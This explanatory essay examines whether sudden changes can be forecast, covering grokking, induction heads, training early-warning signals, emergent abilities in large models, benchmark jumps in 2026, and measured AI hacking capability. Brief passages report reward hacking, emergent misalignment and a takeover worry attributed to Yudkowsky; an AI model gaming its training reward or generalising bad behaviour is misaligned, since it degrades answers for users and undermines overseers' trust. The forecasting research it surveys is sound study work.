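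Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 joins unprompted, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 instead had a threshold of 2, the first person would still join, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the total would stay at one.

The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, and no realistic survey could tell the groups apart. Both begin with exactly one person joining, so that first event doesn't show whether everybody or nobody will follow. Only a complete and accurate list of thresholds would reveal the difference, and people may not know their own.

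This example is fragile because it depends on an unbroken chain of thresholds, but Granovetter found a similar jump in a more natural case, where the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people join. If it rises to 12.3, with no change in the average, virtually everyone does.

An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, published in 2006, shows something similar with real people. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. Some visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these visitors into eight separate groups whose download counts all started at zero. One song finished first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs, as judged by visitors who saw no download counts, seldom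 did very badly, so quality gave some warning of success. But small differences among the first listeners could grow into large ones that nobody could have predicted from the songs alone.

Mobile phones show how hard it can be to forecast adoption even when early sales are public. The United States had about 340,000 subscribers at the end of 1985, 5.3 million in 1990 and 109 million in 2000. *The Economist* reported in 1999 that the consultancy McKinsey had told the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s to expect a total market of about 900,000 by the end of the century. McKinsey based its forecast on heavy handsets, short battery life and expensive calls, all of which later improved. The story was published long after the forecast and may be remembered because the forecast was so bad. But extending the early trend would not have worked either. Subscriptions grew about 15-fold between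 1985 and 1990, and at that rate the country would have had nearly 1.3 billion subscribers by 2000, more than four times its population.

Forecasts do better when they draw on many products. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 31 household products in the United States, most of which sold slowly for years before sales suddenly multiplied. This take-off typically came after the price had fallen to about 63% of its original level, when fewer than 2% of eventual buyers owned the product. Using prices and early sales, their model predicted the year of take-off one year ahead, with an average error of 1.2 years. A manufacturer could use such a forecast to plan a factory, even though the average error was longer than the one-year lead time. The study included only products that eventually succeeded, so it does not show how often the model would have predicted a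 take-off for a product that failed.

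## Sudden learning in small neural networks

Researchers can train a small neural network hundreds of times, whereas they can't rerun the invention of the steam engine. They can also save copies during training, examine every number inside the network, and train other networks in which the sudden change never comes. This makes small networks useful for looking for hidden progress before a sudden change and for counting false alarms.

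### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks often memorise a set of arithmetic problems quickly, do badly on new problems for a long time, and then abruptly learn to solve nearly all of them. They called this *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network before the jump. They trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours. The count starts again at 113, so 100 + 50 is 37, just as 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock on an ordinary clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

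The finished network does these sums with trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, and combines two numbers by the rule

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

This amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is how many times the 113 numbers wind around the circle. With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add the five scores with equal weight, the same wrong answer gets about 1.4, while the right answer gets 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these five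 frequencies, the network's error rose sharply. When they kept these five and removed all the other frequencies, the error fell slightly.

They could then go back and measure how far this mechanism had developed at each stage of training. Their *restricted loss* is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies. Their *excluded loss* is its error on the training sums when it can use everything except those five. A network that relies on memorised answers depends little on the five frequencies, so its excluded loss is low.

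| Passes through the training sums | Visible from outside | Visible inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training error falls, test error stays high | The network memorises and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both errors stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test error suddenly drops | The network sheds its memorised answers |

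The network moves from memorised answers to the trigonometric method because of *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that keeps pulling the network's adjustable values towards zero. The trigonometric method works with smaller values than the memorised answers need, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

So the mechanism grew for about 8,000 passes while test accuracy showed no sign of it. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to measure only because they had already analyzed the finished network. They say their measures cannot predict when the jump will happen.

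The measures may not work for other networks either. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for the same task. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the measure that best tracked progress in addition was not the best one for multiplication.

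### Induction heads

Hidden progress also occurs in language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment (a *token*) in a text. Most language models are *transformers*, layered networks with components called *attention heads* that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

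*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The *previous-token head* comes first and marks each token with the token before it, so that "Dursley" carries the mark "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, finds a token marked with the current one and copies it, which it couldn't do without the marks.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The advantage was below 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, which makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable, and it stayed there for the rest of training. During this window, which falls 1 to 2% of the way through training for large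 models, induction heads formed and the training loss showed a small bump.

The models also became worse at some predictions. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they gave the first "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than they had before, because every earlier "Mrs" in the passage was followed by "Dursley".

Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer transformers cannot combine two heads in sequence, and they never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each token automatically carried information about the one before it, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, almost all the advantage disappeared. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational and comes from only about 15 saved copies per model.

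An induction head needs a previous-token head, so the earlier head should give some warning. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that previous-token heads develop first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked this in three families of publicly available models. One of them, OLMo-2, had a previous-token head after training on 1 billion tokens but could not yet continue repeated patterns. It could at 21 billion, the next point Howe reports. The previous-token head came first, but the saved copies of the model are too widely spaced to show by how much.

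The changes inside a model may also be more gradual than the jump in its performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue patterns, and only their combined effect was abrupt. It also cites two studies of other abilities. In one, attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed before the model improved on a grammar test. In the other, the mechanism for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued.

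These results are good evidence that an ability's parts can form before the ability appears, but weaker evidence that anybody could have used those parts as a warning. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers nearly always study the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier copies of the network.

### Signals that require no knowledge of the mechanism

A more general signal would work even when nobody knows which parts to look for. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer propose one based on the idea that a new skill affects many examples at once. Their method tracks the network's loss on each of a fixed set of examples. Over a moving window of training steps, it calculates how the losses vary together:

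Cᵢⱼ = average of (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓᵢ)(ℓⱼ − mean of ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The entries form a covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues give the strength of the separate patterns in which the losses move, and the warning signal is the variance of those eigenvalues.

Suppose there are ten examples and each loss has a variance of 1. If the losses move independently, all ten eigenvalues are 1 and their variance is 0. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue rises to 5.5, the other nine fall to 0.5, and the variance of the eigenvalues rises to 2.25. The calculation takes little compute because it requires only the losses, which any developer can record.

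Hennick and Corlouer use the physics of phase transitions to explain why growing fluctuations cannot warn of every sudden change. Fluctuations grow before a second-order transition, but not necessarily before a first-order one such as boiling. Hennick and Corlouer make a partial exception for changes that start from a small nucleus, like the first bubble in superheated water, because an observer could detect the nucleus.

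They argue that something similar can happen in training. The network may first have to find a narrow direction in which its loss falls, then move a long way along it. The losses start to move together once the network finds that direction, before the skill works. In our terms, this is closer to an early instance than to a fluctuation signal. They acknowledge that the comparison with physics is loose, because a network in training is not in equilibrium.

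They tested the signal on simplified linear networks, grokking, induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. They report that it worked in all four without tuning. But they already knew a transition would occur in each case, and Howe criticises them for giving no lead times or false-alarm rates. False alarms seem likely, because many losses would also move together when a network learns a skill gradually. The signal would also miss a new skill if none of the chosen examples involved it.

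Another general signal measures whether the order of training matters. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trains a network on one small batch of examples and then another, and repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order. The signal is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the network's values after each order, and the denominator multiplies the sizes of the two training steps. If the error changes at a constant slope around the network's current position, both orders lead to the same place and D is zero. D grows as the surface becomes more curved.

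Xu tested six kinds of clock arithmetic. The networks grokked four of them after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps, and D started to rise 600 to 1,600 steps earlier. The networks never learned the other two, but D still grew 30- to 50-fold. On the four they grokked, it grew 10- to 1,000-fold, so an observer could not tell from a 40-fold rise whether grokking would follow.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends the test to translating simple commands into actions and to counting nested brackets. D rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on brackets and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on commands. A second signal, which tracks whether the network's values move mainly in one direction, changed before grokking on brackets but after it on commands.

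Xu also finds that slower training gives proportionally longer warnings. For the commands, the fitted rule is

lead time = 0.149 × (steps to grokking)^1.18

The formula fits closely overall but fails for slow training. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps to grok, but the formula puts the warning about 140,000 steps before grokking, which would be before training began.

Some signals appear only as the change happens. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained one small model on Shakespeare, letter by letter. Its word statistics shifted abruptly while its loss curve looked smooth. The shift came as the model began to produce real words, so it would have confirmed the new ability but not predicted it.

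### A scored forecasting test

A developer who gets an alarm during training needs to know when the ability will arrive and how often such alarms are wrong. Howe tested both for induction heads, using 45 small transformers and an artificial language in which passages repeat. Thirty of the networks differed only in their random starting values. The other 15 could not acquire the ability, ten because they read a version of the language with no repetitions and five because they had only one layer.

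The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present once repetition improved the network's predictions by at least 2 nats on two checks in a row, which happened after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. An improvement of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

| Rule | Rank correlation with the time of emergence | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
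| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the alarms came in the same order as the abilities. The two rules matched that order equally well, but the loss rule usually raised its alarm after the change had begun. In one case it was 25 steps late, even though Howe had used hindsight to give it the best possible setting.

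Howe used half of the 30 runs to develop a forecast based on the alarm. It predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would arrive, and it was correct for all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, a forecast based on the earlier runs would have needed a window of about 1,750 steps. The alarm never went off in the 15 networks that could not acquire the ability.

Howe then finalized the rule, published it and tested it on new networks. The forecast was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. Each test also included three networks that could not acquire the ability, and the rule raised no alarm for any of them.

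The next test was designed to trigger false alarms. In the first language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only for continuing repetitions. In the new language, the next token also depended on the token before the current one, so the head was useful even without repetition. The alarm now went off in all 10 runs in which the induction ability could not form. A previous-token head is therefore a good sign of future induction only if the network has no other use for the head.

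Howe had expected this and prepared a second rule, which also required a slight improvement on repeated passages at the same check. The second rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. It ranked 10 successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The lead of 975 steps depended on the training settings. Halving the size of the training steps made the gap between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came on average after about 84% of the steps needed for the ability to appear. Howe therefore switched to a proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. The rule was correct in all five runs of another blind test.

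This rule is much less precise than the first. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the rule predicts that the ability will appear between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, a range nearly as wide as that for all 30 original runs. The false-alarm results are also based on few cases. Across all the tests, the rule suited to each language raised no alarms in 33 blocked runs, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would also raise none about one time in 20.

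Howe's results were worse for the study's 466 grokking runs, some of which used clock arithmetic. In some of those, the network had built the right internal structure but something else kept it from solving new problems. These runs showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones did before their jump, so no rule could keep false alarms to 5%. A signal that needed no knowledge of the mechanism at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but in a new test it raised false alarms, and it had mainly been detecting Howe's changes to the training. Howe sees this as a reason for caution about signals like Hennick and Corlouer's, although theirs is a different signal.

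Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, and no one seems to have independently replicated it or published criticism of it yet. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before running the tests, but did not register them with a third party. The paper reports many failed predictions, which makes the successful ones more credible. All the work ran on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat it without expensive hardware.

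### From small networks to large models

Howe's method requires someone to name the ability in advance and to know a part that forms before it. Researchers have studied induction heads closely since 2022, but Howe notes that most abilities that worry people have no known precursor. The trap language shows that even a known precursor can mislead when it has other uses.

It also requires comparison runs, some that gain the ability and some that don't, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once. Public models don't provide the missing comparison either. Howe examined five versions of Pythia, a family of language models, that share the same batch size and text length. All five acquired induction heads at the same saved copy. That fits an existing formula that predicts the timing from such settings, but because the timing doesn't vary, these models can't be used to test whether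 an alarm predicts it.

Howe suggests building comparison runs by removing whatever the ability needs from the training data. This is possible at a moderate scale. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion adjustable values whose developers filtered out text related to biological hazards, and the models did not acquire that knowledge. The developers did this for safety, but similar models, if someone paid to train them, could show how often an alarm goes off when an ability is missing.

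Grokking may be a particularly poor guide to large models. Nanda's network trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, while a large language model reads much of its text only once or a few times. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the numerical results apply to large models. They also report that a language model usually acquires abilities at similar stages each time it is trained, but that some runs differ substantially. A forecast for one expensive run could be wrong even if the method works well on average.

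Some forecasts don't require knowing the mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores in training while its answers become worse for users. The researchers predicted it from general measurements, such as how much the model's behaviour had changed and how varied its answers were. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method ranked the first as riskier 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They still had to decide beforehand what counted as reward hacking and collect examples.

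## Jumps in the test scores of large AI models

Developers of large language models can forecast one number fairly well. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, falls steadily as the model gets more computing power, more training text and more adjustable values, or *parameters*. A common formula for it is

L = L₀ + c/N^α

where N is the number of parameters, c and α are constants, and L₀ is the error that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. Each doubling of N shrinks the rest of the error by the same percentage. Developers fit formulas like this, called *scaling laws*, to small models and use them to predict the loss of large ones. But a forecast of the loss doesn't tell them which new tasks the model will be able to do.

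### Reports of sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and calls them *emergent*. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

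In another test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full size of 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and 540 billion parameters. The smaller models' flat scores had given no sign that a larger one would succeed.

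Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. They added that the size at which an ability appears can vary, since a model trained on better text may acquire it at a smaller size.

Physicists use "emergent" more broadly. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has but its parts lack, and argues that nobody has shown that such a property must be unpredictable. The wetness of water is emergent in this sense but easy to predict. Likewise, an ability could be missing from every small model and still be predictable.

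### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p³⁰.

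| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of errors but adds only four percentage points to the score, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 53. A model at 0.80 would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so an observer couldn't tell it from a model that had learned nothing.

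Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the models improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers completely right than it would have by guessing.

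Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the 204 tasks in BIG-bench. More than 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under just two of its 39 kinds of score. One requires the whole answer to match, and the other gives a point only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. Part of that figure may reflect how widely BIG-bench uses those two scores. But they also produced new jumps on purpose by scoring image-processing networks more strictly, which is good evidence that strict scoring can create a jump by itself.

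The formula p³⁰ is only an approximation, because a model that gets one token wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. It explains why steady improvement can look sudden, but not why accuracy per token improves or how good a model will be at a task that nobody has scored in this way. Wei and colleagues had already found hidden progress on six BIG-bench tasks, where small models assigned more and more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed flat. They could not use this progress to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

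### Does the jump matter if the progress was gradual?

Often only a completely correct result is useful. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not arrive. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in reply to Schaeffer's argument, and it seems right. The jump from 4% to 74% is real for someone using the model, although a forecaster may still be able to predict it from the accuracy per token.

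A success rate that rounds to zero on an ordinary test can already matter in use if repeated attempts cost little and a computer can check them automatically. For example, if a model solves a programming problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one solution about 63% of the time.

Some jumps also remain when researchers switch to a score that can rise gradually. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Besides counting correct choices, they measured the probability each model gave to the correct option. This probability still stayed flat and then began to climb. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

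Researchers also need to choose the smoother score carefully. Schaeffer's team removed some of LaMDA's jumps by using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is twice as good, although neither model has any information about the answer. Du and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that the Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task. The evidence from LaMDA is therefore weaker than the evidence from GPT-3's arithmetic.

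A jump can also depend on the mix of questions. If a test contains easy and hard questions, the average can hide steady progress within each group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different scoring method, subset of questions and prompt before treating it as a change in the model itself.

### Ways to see a jump early

Counting wrong tokens is the early measure that takes the least computation, but it works only for answers that can be partly right. When an answer can only be right or wrong, an observer can ask the same question many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), models answered each question repeatedly until one or two answers passed or they had made about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate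 is 1 in 20,000, which would score as zero on an ordinary test.

These tiny success rates often followed a regular curve,

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

which comes from assuming that the error on each token follows a scaling law. Hu and colleagues fitted it to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. That degree of accuracy was partly luck. Three other predictions made with the same method were too high by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. The larger model used only about two and a half times as much training compute as the largest one in the fit, so the test says little about predictions further ahead.

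On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, success rates rose faster than the curve's formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task. If one works slightly in small models and improves slowly, while the other starts much worse and improves quickly, the early successes will all come from the first. A forecast based on those successes will miss the faster rise when the second mechanism overtakes the first. A two-mechanism curve fits the data better, but they have not looked inside the models to check whether both mechanisms exist. They also show that another proposed explanation, that these tasks need several steps of reasoning, would make progress slow down, because the hardest step eventually holds back the whole answer.

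Detecting low success rates by repeated sampling also takes many attempts. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failures, which is feasible for short answers but practically impossible for a task that takes a day. Repeated sampling also doesn't help with multiple-choice tests, where guessing already scores 25% on four options.

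### Loss thresholds and fine-tuning

Du and colleagues plotted scores against training loss instead of model size, after training more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained briefly. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and a set of school mathematics problems in each of the two languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

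Anyone who knows that the threshold is a loss of 2.2 can use a scaling law to predict when a planned model will reach it, possibly long before training starts. But Du's team found the threshold by training models that crossed it. For a task that every existing model fails, a falling loss shows that models are improving, but not how much further it must fall before they succeed. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to the text the team trained on and the way they divided it into tokens.

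Snell and colleagues try to locate an unknown threshold with *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model a little more on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so weaker models can already show the ability. The more examples it receives, the earlier this happens. They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, found the threshold for each number, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt:

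E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C come from the fit.

They used saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would start to succeed. With all the saved copies, the predictions for four tests were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then removed the strongest copies to see how early the method still worked. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that developers use four times as much training compute each year.

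| Test | Lead in training compute | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | about 13 months |
| School mathematics | 3.9 times | about 12 months |
| Grammatical sentences | 2.3 times | about 7 months |
| Common sense | 1.9 times | about 6 months |

Twelve months would be a useful warning, but larger models had already succeeded on these tests. The mathematics result is also less secure, because one prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also tried a harder example, APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored between 0.04% and 0.16%. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test.

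The method requires someone to choose a task and collect examples of it beforehand. It may also work less well for long tasks that combine many skills. For comparison, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but those were tasks where the small models already had some success.

### How often scores follow a trend

These experiments each examined a few tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tests from an earlier study to measure how common predictable improvement is. Scores followed a smooth, predictable relationship with the loss on only 18 of the 46 tests (39%).

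Only some of the other 28 tests showed sudden improvement. On the rest, scores got worse as the loss fell, went down and then up, had no visible trend, or were too noisy to use. The 39% also depends on what counts as predictable, since a curve that stays flat and then rises might be predictable to someone who knew its shape.

Two research groups used ten of the same tests, and their results followed different trends on three of them. Scores on a common-sense test went up and down in one group's models and improved smoothly in the other's, possibly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a developer must check for a trend on each test and in each set-up before relying on it. Their data came from only two projects, and they accept that better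 techniques might give better results.

Some of the trouble may come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. For each model size, they tried different combinations of training settings, such as the size of the training steps. With four combinations they saw no scaling law, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

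Small models are much more sensitive to these choices. About 8% of random settings brought the smallest model close to its best possible loss, compared with 28% for a model with 134 million parameters. Someone who tried four random settings would find a good one 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the larger one. The small model would often look worse than it was, which could hide a trend or create a false jump. This suggests that choosing settings carefully could improve forecasts from small models, but the experiment only covered predictions of loss, not of individual abilities. Small errors also add up when a prediction reaches far ahead. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extrapolating task scores as an unsolved problem, even with carefully chosen measures.

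### A jumping test and a steady index in 2026

In 2026 two measures suggested very different rates of AI progress. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

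Meanwhile, the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose at its usual rate. The best score on the index has grown by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and Astra at 167.

Both can be true. In a simple model of testing, a system with ability A has a score of

1/(1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where s determines how quickly the score rises as ability passes that difficulty. If A grows steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly and then levels off near 100%. For the score to rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, s(A − D) has to grow by about 5.8. An increase of 7 points in A over half a year is enough if s is about 0.8. Over the same months, a much easier test would stay near 100% and a much harder one near zero. A combined index can rise steadily because different tests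 go through their steep stretch at different times.

New tests are also especially likely to show jumps. Their designers choose tasks that current models fail, because a test that models already pass would be of little use. Scores therefore start near zero and can only stay there or rise. Looking only at new tests would exaggerate how often abilities jump.

A July score gave some warning of the September one. On 24 July the ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A straight line through the March and July percentages would have predicted about 40% for early September. A straight line through the corresponding values of s(A − D), about −5.3 and −0.8, would have predicted about 65%, much closer to the actual 62.7%. This calculation relies on hindsight and assumes that the three scores are comparable, although the models came from two companies. Even so, it suggests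 that someone who expected an S-shaped curve could have anticipated the result about six weeks ahead. Nobody could have drawn such a line in March, because every score was still close to zero.

The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that included OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, but a forecaster interested in what people can do with Astra would also want the 99.9% figure.

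The index is better for judging the overall pace of progress, because it doesn't depend on one test's steep stretch. But a government worried about one dangerous ability needs a test of that ability and an estimate of the index level at which scores on that test start to rise steeply. That estimate is fairly easy to make once some models score a few percent on the test. Before then, the index alone could be falsely reassuring, and the forecaster has to rely on finer scoring, repeated sampling or fine-tuning.

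### Hacking ability as a watched threshold

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It counts the steps each model completes as well as the complete attacks. Models were averaging 16 steps before any of them finished, but they would all have scored zero if the Institute had counted only complete attacks. Later, a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later result was 6 of 10.

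The earlier arithmetic applies here too. Suppose that a model completes each step with probability p and stops at its first failure. The average number of steps completed is

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

which equals 16 when p is about 0.953. At that value, the model would finish all 32 steps about 21% of the time. The fact that none had finished suggests that the later steps were harder than the earlier ones, though with few attempts it could also be bad luck. To finish 30% of the time, p has to be about 0.963, and to finish 60% of the time, about 0.984. A rise of three percentage points in reliability per step could thus take a model from averaging half the attack to completing it more often than not.

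The step count was a useful warning because an average of 16 gave good reason to think that complete attacks might be close, while a record of zero successes would have suggested that they were far off. But the count could not show when they would come. A model might have stayed at 16 for years if the next step had required a skill it lacked, and nobody has published how often such partial scores stall. The difference between the two later results may be due to chance, since two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time even if the true success rate had been 45% both times.

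The Institute's trend estimates did offer dates, but progress was faster than they predicted. The estimates track the length of the hacking tasks that models can usually complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the Institute reported that recent models were ahead of its earlier trend. If this length doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years. If it doubles every four months, the same growth takes one year, and defences planned around the slower rate would be ready a year late.

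OpenAI's classification of its models changed quickly over the same period. Its safety policy has two levels for dangerous hacking ability. Roughly, a "High" model could remove important obstacles to large-scale attacks, and a "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" model, as a precaution. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named Astra as its first "Critical" model.

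The lower level served as a warning of the higher one, at least for people who took it seriously. But the seven months are the time between two decisions by a company, and either decision could have come before or after the ability appeared. Only one model had gone on to the second level, so the interval also can't be used to predict the next such move.

OpenAI used some of the time to tighten its controls, and it planned to limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. People outside the company had less notice. On 7 August, 27 days before it began releasing the model, OpenAI first said publicly that it could not rule out the "Critical" level.

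## AI that speeds up AI research

An AI system that is good at AI research might make the next system arrive sooner, unlike one that is good at hacking. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, each advance helps bring about the next. The question is whether people would notice the speed-up while it was still small.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in online conversations in September 2021. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He forecast that world output, which doubles about every 25 years, would double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the gap might be a month or an hour. He expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until AI killed everyone.

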